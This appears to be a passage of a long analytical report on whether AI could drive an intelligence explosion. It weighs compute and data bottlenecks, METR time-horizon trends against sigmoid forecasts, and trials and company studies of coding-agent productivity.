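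The second assumption is closer to how companies develop frontier models, but the data behind it are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They measure the number of near-frontier experiments as the ratio of research compute to training compute, so they in effect assumed that this number never changed. Their second estimate therefore comes from how staff numbers moved with relative prices, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

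People who doubt that experiments will hold research back point out that companies rarely test ideas at full size. If a run at a thousandth of the size predicts the result, the compute for one frontier experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu answer that a fixed reduction in size doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. The company can run a thousand times as many experiments from the start, but adding AI researchers still doesn't increase that number. It would grow if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs, so that the runs could keep shrinking.

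Another reply is that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this holds only for questions that researchers can settle on weaker models. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the company can run twice as many experiments at that quality. But the company will also use the method to train a better model on all its chips, and experiments near the new frontier will need as much compute as experiments near the old one did.

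Both replies depend on how much small experiments can reveal about large models.

### Gains that grow with scale

Small experiments reveal little about some of the most important discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues studied where software progress in language models had come from. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000.

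Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer features with older ones. Most features saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main kind of language model before the transformer, but the measured combined gain was only 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

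They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach one level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a lower level it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening. In a projection to the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Better balancing of model size against training text, which also matters more in larger runs, cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together cut it by a factor of only 2.6.

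The total in a later revision of the paper is 3,360, about half the figure Tadepalli used. Counted in doublings, 88% of it comes from changes whose benefit depends on scale.

The projection extends far beyond the models tested. The largest had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the projection's 2023 compute budget was over a million times that of the smallest runs used in the fit. Ho and colleagues had also fitted equations to published models and found that changes in the scaling exponent contributed very little. Direct comparisons are better evidence that the exponents differ, but the factor of 352 depends on that difference persisting across a huge range of sizes. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress when the difference was made 25% larger or smaller.

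This dependence on scale can make software seem to improve when only the training runs are growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one modern kind of transformer seems to become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs as training runs grow, even if nobody discovers anything new. Its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

With fixed chips, that apparent progress would stop, and AI researchers would have to rely on many small improvements or on rare inventions as important as the transformer. Such inventions are hard to recognise on small machines. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might perform worse than existing ones in a small test but better in a large one, so a researcher who tested only at small scale would discard them. A series of small tests can reveal the trend, as theirs did, but the result then depends on a long extrapolation.

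Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit with an extreme model, in which ability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. With compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 lifts ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising algorithm quality further, to a million, adds nothing until the company has more compute.

They also offer a reason to think progress could continue with a fixed number of chips. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because companies kept building larger machines and paid for methods that used them well. If the number of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would look harder for methods that get more out of the same machine, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, since almost nobody at the leading companies has had to work with fixed compute for long. But the evidence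 so far comes from research done while compute was growing, and nobody knows what researchers would have found with fixed compute.

### Text, synthetic data and checkable answers

A larger model also needs more text to learn from. The usual rule, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, is to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text has to grow about 2.2-fold a year, and the amount people write does not grow that fast. Companies can collect more existing text, but Gundlach and colleagues note that they may have to accept worse text as their datasets grow.

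Choosing text more carefully helps. The makers of one filtered dataset claim that it makes training ten times as efficient, although most older web datasets in their study were within a factor of three of one another. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering is probably a one-time gain, since a company can remove the same bad text only once. They also report a disagreement about how much the data shortage matters. Some think most so-called algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would make data a serious bottleneck. Others think most of it helps models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage much less serious.

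Models can also write training text. Unless it is checked, this synthetic data contains the model's mistakes along with its knowledge. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check many of the answers, so a model can attempt a problem hundreds of times and learn from the attempts that pass. The supply of practice then depends on compute and good problems instead of on what people have written. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems could help design the problems too.

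That favours code-writing AI, but it also suggests uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in fields with checkable answers, such as software, games and mathematics, with slower progress where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

AI research includes both kinds of work. An AI can rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chips and measure within minutes whether the new version is faster. But if the code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Testing a new design for the whole model takes far more time and compute, because its benefits may appear only at large scale. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, a single change of this kind produced 72% of the progress, again counted in doublings. AI may therefore produce a burst of easily tested improvements that fades when they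 run out, unless it also gets better at the slower, compute-heavy research.

### Training time and the limits of parallel work

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and thinking faster does not shorten it. With a fixed number of chips, a one-month run gets a third of the compute of a three-month run, which lowers the model's score on the capabilities index by about 7 points.

At today's pace, a company might reasonably wait the two extra months for those 7 points. But if software efficiency doubled every month, two months of better software would bring a factor of four, while the longer run would gain a factor of three from its extra compute. The company would do better to train for one month at a time and start each run with the latest methods. Long training runs would therefore slow the beginning of an explosion, but companies could shorten them as progress sped up.

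Code-writing AIs couldn't shorten the time needed to produce each new generation to nothing, because training consists of many small adjustments, each of which depends on the one before, and testing takes time too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a minimum generation time is enough to rule out growth that becomes infinite.

Experiments also run in sequence, because the result of one determines what to try next. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a method, keeps the best, tests ten changes to it, keeps the best again, and tests ten more changes. It runs 30 experiments in three rounds. If each round takes a week, extra researchers can't bring the total below three weeks. The team could finish in one week by testing every combination at once, but that would take 1,000 experiments and about 33 times as much compute. Companies with a fixed number of chips can rarely spare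 that much.

Adding researchers can therefore bring much less than proportional gains. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a penalty on parallel work, like the λ below 1 in the standard economic model. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that huge numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.

### Naam's case from diminishing returns

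In September 2026, Naam combined several of these limits into a case against a runaway. He argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive AI numbers, that real research is harder than the tests suggest, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. Better AI may be one of those resources. If research became 50% harder every year, AI that made researchers 50% more productive every year would only keep progress steady. Companies could then hand more of their work to AI without progress speeding up. From the best current data, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

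Whether returns diminish depends on the choice of axes. A chart of the capabilities index against compute flattens sharply, because each extra 15 points takes ten times as much compute. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the same data form a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues use a third scale, on which ability grows exponentially with the index. Doubling the compute then multiplies ability by about 90, so returns seem to increase. None of these charts can show on its own whether AI progress will run away.

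The strength of the loop is a better measure because it does not depend on the scale, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They calculate that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that rise must make AI research about 1% more productive, or about 15% for each full point.

To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in staff productivity usually speeds up research by a smaller amount, because research also needs compute.

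By this estimate, the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, not the 5 to 10 times that Naam gives. But Naam credits the same model for his chart of the loop's strength, and his range follows if AI made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. A gain of that size is at least as believable as a fourfold gain in research as a whole.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes returns to research effort of exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold drops to about 8% a point, and the 9% figure would exceed it. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, better software helps a company with fixed chips less than this calculation assumes, and the threshold should be higher.

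Naam's conclusion that the loop is currently too weak is therefore reasonable, but his factor of 5 to 10 is much less well supported. The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

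## Fitting curves to measured AI capability

Arguments about the shape of AI progress usually involve one chart, METR's plot of AI models' time horizons against their release dates. When the horizons are on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, so growth looks exponential. In February 2026, three researchers fitted a sigmoid to much the same points and found that its inflection point had already passed. METR has since measured stronger models, so this is one of the few plateau forecasts we can check.

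### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. The shortest tasks take seconds and the longest take more than a working day. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. AI models then attempt each task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

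For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the person's time, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

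These are averages over many tasks, and results vary a lot from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people in the comparison are new to the project, like a new contractor, and somebody who already knew it might need far less time.

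### The trend and its weak points

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured the trend again. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with confidence intervals where METR reports them.

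| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 a year, and a doubling every 131 days multiplies it by about 7. Growth seems to have sped up, but some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The enlarged task set lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper even though the models had not changed.

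Another part of the speed-up may come from using human time to measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Growth in the horizon may therefore exaggerate progress in those two years, but this can't explain why the horizon has kept growing fast since then, on tasks where difficulty does rise steadily. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

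The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate, and it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are too long by the same factor, the line on the chart moves up but its slope stays the same.

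An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that researchers can't test for with the public data.

### When the tasks become too easy

A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can measure it only with tasks that the model sometimes fails. When a model passes nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is longer than most of those tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can shift the estimate by many hours.

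In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours), up from about five for its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but said she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

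In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's ability but judged the advance to be roughly on trend. By then, the chart could show that a model was very good but gave little indication of how good, so a slowdown among the best models would have been hard to see.

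METR published results from a harder set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), so there is no sign of a slowdown. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend a week or more on a task so that METR can time them. This makes the number of hours much less certain than the direction of the trend.

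### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 leading models from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per year stops rising and starts to fall, was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid in its original paper, but the inflection point was far in the future.

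The new sigmoid fitted the points much better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340, which means it typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But the comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself, so a 20% error on a 173-minute horizon adds about 1,200 to the total squared error, while an error of a factor of two on a 4-minute horizon adds at most 16. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and both curves were tested on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all this.

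Its second model explains why growth might look exponential and then stop. It splits a model's ability into two parts. Base ability comes from training on text, and reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem in steps, as OpenAI's o1 began to do in September 2024. The parts multiply:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

The model fits separate sigmoids to base ability and reasoning ability. Base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. On this fit, reasoning took over as the source of growth just as base ability began to level off, and progress would soon level off too without another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

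Ge and colleagues say they wanted to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to establish a rigorous forecast. They call continued exponential growth plausible but argue that the data do not support it, even in the short term. Later measurements are relevant to that claim.

### The forecast against later measurements

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (released that July) had one of 109 minutes. The fitted sigmoid's ceiling must therefore be a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours. The table compares later models with that curve and with an exponential that starts at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubles every 196 days.

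| Model | Sigmoid | Exponential | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.9 hours | 2.9 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.2 hours | 3.8 hours | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| GPT-6 Astra (by November 2026) | 3.4 hours | 10.5 hours at most | About a working week |

The paper leaves out Opus 4.5, whose figure METR published seven weeks before the paper's date. That figure alone would not have refuted the sigmoid, because its interval extends well below the sigmoid's ceiling. Opus 4.6 is a much stronger test. METR measured it on the enlarged task set, which gave some models longer horizons, but raising the ceiling by 55%, the largest of those increases, only brings it to the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

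The two-part model has to be tested separately because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Under this model, the horizon would have been just under six hours at the reasoning inflection in June, about twice GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. Both parts would then be at least halfway to their ceilings, so each could at most double, and the horizon could never exceed about 23 hours. A working week is well above that limit. This evidence is weaker because it relies on the new tasks and their estimated times, but it supports the same conclusion.

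The sigmoids failed within months. The slower exponential also did badly, predicting only about a third of Opus 4.6's horizon. Ge and colleagues were right that forecasts from this chart are fragile, but the error was in the opposite direction from the one they suggested. Their data included only about a year of reasoning models, and one more model was enough to change the conclusion. Because logistic fits are so sensitive to small differences in the data, METR doesn't use them.

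### Why percentage scores always trace an S

Most tests of AI give a score out of 100%, so a chart of scores over time flattens near the top however fast the underlying ability is growing. Suppose two series of models take the same test. In the first series, the odds of a right answer rise 4.5-fold every year. In the second, improvement accelerates: the odds rise 1.6-fold in the first year, 2.7-fold in the second, and so on up to 12-fold in the fifth.

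| Year | Steady improvement | Accelerating improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 18% |
| 3 | 82% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

The scores in both columns follow an S-curve. In the accelerating series, the score rises 38 points in the fourth year and only 11 in the fifth, even though the odds improve most in the fifth. When the score is near zero, most questions are still too hard even for a better model, and when it is near 100%, few wrong answers are left to correct.

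The 2026 Substack essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes charts that ignore this. It examines four tests to which the management professor Ethan Mollick had fitted exponentials. On a set of very hard science questions, scores had risen from about 12% to 94%, and the exponential overestimated the scores of all eight of the latest models. On a test comparing AI with experts at professional work, the exponential would have passed 100% in April 2026. The essay is right that a logistic curve suits these scores better. But it also treats them as evidence against exponential improvement in AI, which they aren't, because scores capped at 100% would follow an S-curve even if the underlying ability were accelerating.

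A time horizon has no cap because it is measured in hours, but the task set still limits what it can measure. When models pass almost every task, the horizon's error bars become too wide to distinguish one strong model from another, though the horizon itself doesn't flatten as a score would. METR has replaced the tasks with longer ones and can do so again, but each replacement makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

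### What a longer horizon leaves out

Small gains in reliability can produce large gains in the horizon. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% the figure is about 138 steps, and at 99.75% about 277. The horizon has doubled twice while accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point. Sinha and others make this argument about language models in work cited by Ge and colleagues. An AI with a 277-step horizon can do useful jobs that one with a 69-step horizon can't. But an AI could keep extending its horizon this way without having better ideas or better judgement.

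METR's tasks also favour what AI does best, since they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. The study included computer use and self-driving, though METR warned that the data for many of these fields were less robust. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's is between six and seven doublings behind, or about two and a half years if both horizons double every 131 days. If the field's horizon grows more slowly, the gap widens.

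Nobody has a reliable growth rate for AI judgement. METR's November update included tasks without a checkable answer. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may be improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to fit any curve to the results.

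Results from ordinary work raise further difficulties for these curves. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that score highest on Epoch's capabilities index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

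Those ratios are hard to interpret because even a few tasks that nobody could complete can greatly lower a horizon measured at high reliability. METR (2026) notes that if 2% of the tasks in its own tests are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon is zero. If one in four of the tasks that employees hand to an AI is impossible or too vague, the 80% horizon is zero even for a perfect model. Naam's comparison is still good evidence that a model with a working-week horizon can't necessarily take over a week of an employee's work. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, because measuring that would require tracking the same kinds of work over a longer period.

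The Substack essay also suggests that horizons may be growing partly because companies let models run for longer. Once a model is good enough to benefit from extra time, using more computing power per task extends its horizon without improving the model. On one set of puzzles in the essay, the leading version of GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt, while a version of GPT-5.1 with much lower scores cost $0.28. This matters for an intelligence explosion because a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep increasing the computing power it uses on each task.

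### Whether exponentials become sigmoids in time

People who doubt the trend often reply that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, agrees but points out that we can't predict from this when growth will level off or how capable AI will be by then. It could happen next month, or long after AI has passed the level that people worry about.

He collects cases in which forecasters called the bend too early. For years, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projected that yearly additions of solar power would level off at about their current amount, but additions kept growing at the same rate. His leading example is the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues. That is a little harsh, since the paper disclaimed any forecast, but its curve did bend too early.

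Airspeed records show how forecasters can go wrong either by predicting a lasting plateau too early or by extrapolating past a real one. By Alexander's account, three or four generations of technology produced these records, from propellers to several kinds of jet. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. A forecaster who knew the limits of propellers could have predicted their plateau correctly and still badly underestimated how fast aircraft would become. But the last generation stopped at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough economic reason to build something faster. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier generations would have missed that plateau.

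Stacked S-curves can therefore add up to an exponential, but only while new ones keep starting. Suppose each new method makes AI ten times better over two years and then adds nothing more. If a new method starts every two years, ability rises tenfold every two years. If one starts only every four years, two-year plateaus separate the gains and the average growth rate halves. If AI research shortens the wait to one year, the methods overlap and the growth rate doubles.

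Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed number of technologies whose effects multiply. If three technologies each grow by 50% a year, their combined effect at first grows about 3.4-fold a year. Growth slows to 2.25-fold a year when the first levels off and to 1.5-fold when the second does, then stops when the third does. The plateau follows from the assumption that no fourth technology appears. Their best answer to people who expect the trend to continue is that this expectation also rests on an assumption, that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming on time. Such breakthroughs have come often in the past decade, but that doesn't guarantee another.

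Like Sandberg and colleagues, Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand the process behind it. For people who don't understand that process, he proposes Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, making it seven years old, so by this rule it would last about another seven. Under the distribution he uses, a trend of age *T* has an *x* ÷ (*T* + *x*) chance of ending within the next *x* years, so the chance of a bend within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%.

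That figure depends heavily on the starting date. Dating the current trend from 2023, when METR's doubling time had shortened, gives 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, while starting with the revival of neural networks in 2012 gives about 13%. The rule helps correct the habit of expecting every trend to end now, but it can't settle a disagreement between people who are looking at different trends.

Alexander asks people who predict a plateau either to give a model of AI progress or to explain why they reject Lindy's Law. A critic could build a model around computing power and calculate the effect of a slowdown, although Alexander reports that forecasters who study AI progress closely expect companies to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. In the earlier example, growth in training compute dropped from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, and progress slowed to about three quarters of its old pace.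 The same slowdown would lengthen the doubling time of the time horizon from 3.6 months to about 4.8. The points on METR's chart would still lie on a straight line, but a less steep one, and with error bars as wide as those for Opus 4.6, the difference would take several more generations of models to detect.

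## Experiments on whether code-writing AI speeds up programmers

A model with a long time horizon may not help people finish their work sooner, because they still have to explain each task, check the result and fix it. Researchers test this by comparing programmers' work with AI to similar work without it. In the best-known comparison, from early 2025, AI made programmers slower. That result is now out of date, but it changed how researchers treat people's own accounts of how much AI helps them.

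### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. The researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, producing more code or splitting one job into several could not make AI look helpful.

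Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

Screen recordings showed the programmers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the programmers' familiarity with them and the AI's unreliability. They said AI might still substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

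The trial had only 16 people and its interval barely excludes zero, so it is weak evidence about the exact size of the slowdown. It is much better evidence that experienced people can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (interval 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

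The trial required people to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

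Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the programmer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured time saving is 5%.

The first trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls keeping tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Even in early 2025, the true slowdown may therefore have been somewhat smaller than 19%.

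The tasks that programmers did submit to the second trial show no sign of enormous gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. If AI made some programmers several times faster, it did so mainly on tasks they didn't submit to the trial.

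Giving everyone the same task avoids this selection but makes the work less realistic. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the agent group did little better, despite starting from better code. The students used GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than today's models, but a stronger model would not by itself help people understand code they hadn't written.

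### Code that passes its tests but fails review

The 2025 slowdown surprised people partly because the best models were already passing about half of SWE-bench Verified. This test automatically checks a model's solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. In a March 2026 study for METR, Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush asked how many of those solutions a project would accept.

The study recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge into a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems without being told who or what had written them. Nearly all of these solutions had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds, so the study divides each model's acceptance rate by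 68%.

Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores (35 without it), and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Some of the rejected code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided. But the models had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their code after a review, and METR doesn't claim that AI can't pass one. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

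Whether the gap is growing matters more for an intelligence explosion than its size. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference is not significant at the 5% level, and it falls to about 4 points if we count only models that were the best of their day. The study is therefore a weak reason to discount the growth in test scores, though it is a good reason to discount their level.

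### Two companies that adopted coding agents

Companies can observe far more programmers than researchers can in a trial, but they rarely assign tools at random. They usually count pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and merge.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They used the output of colleagues who never tried the agents to estimate what the first adopters would have produced without them. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain didn't clearly fade over four months. Microsoft's programmers already had other AI tools, so the result measures only the gain from adding agents to them.

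The same people merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Some of the increase may reflect the work they had that week, since a run of small, easy jobs would also produce many pull requests. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

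In June 2025, the other company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The paper compared changes in each developer's output with changes among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same, and estimated that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold rise.

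That estimate depends on the method. With two stricter methods, the average gain was 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. AI raised output by 44% in code the company started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older code, which fits METR's result on mature projects.

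As Amdahl's law would suggest, the delay moved to code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that the company had to reverse didn't rise, but that is a crude measure of quality.

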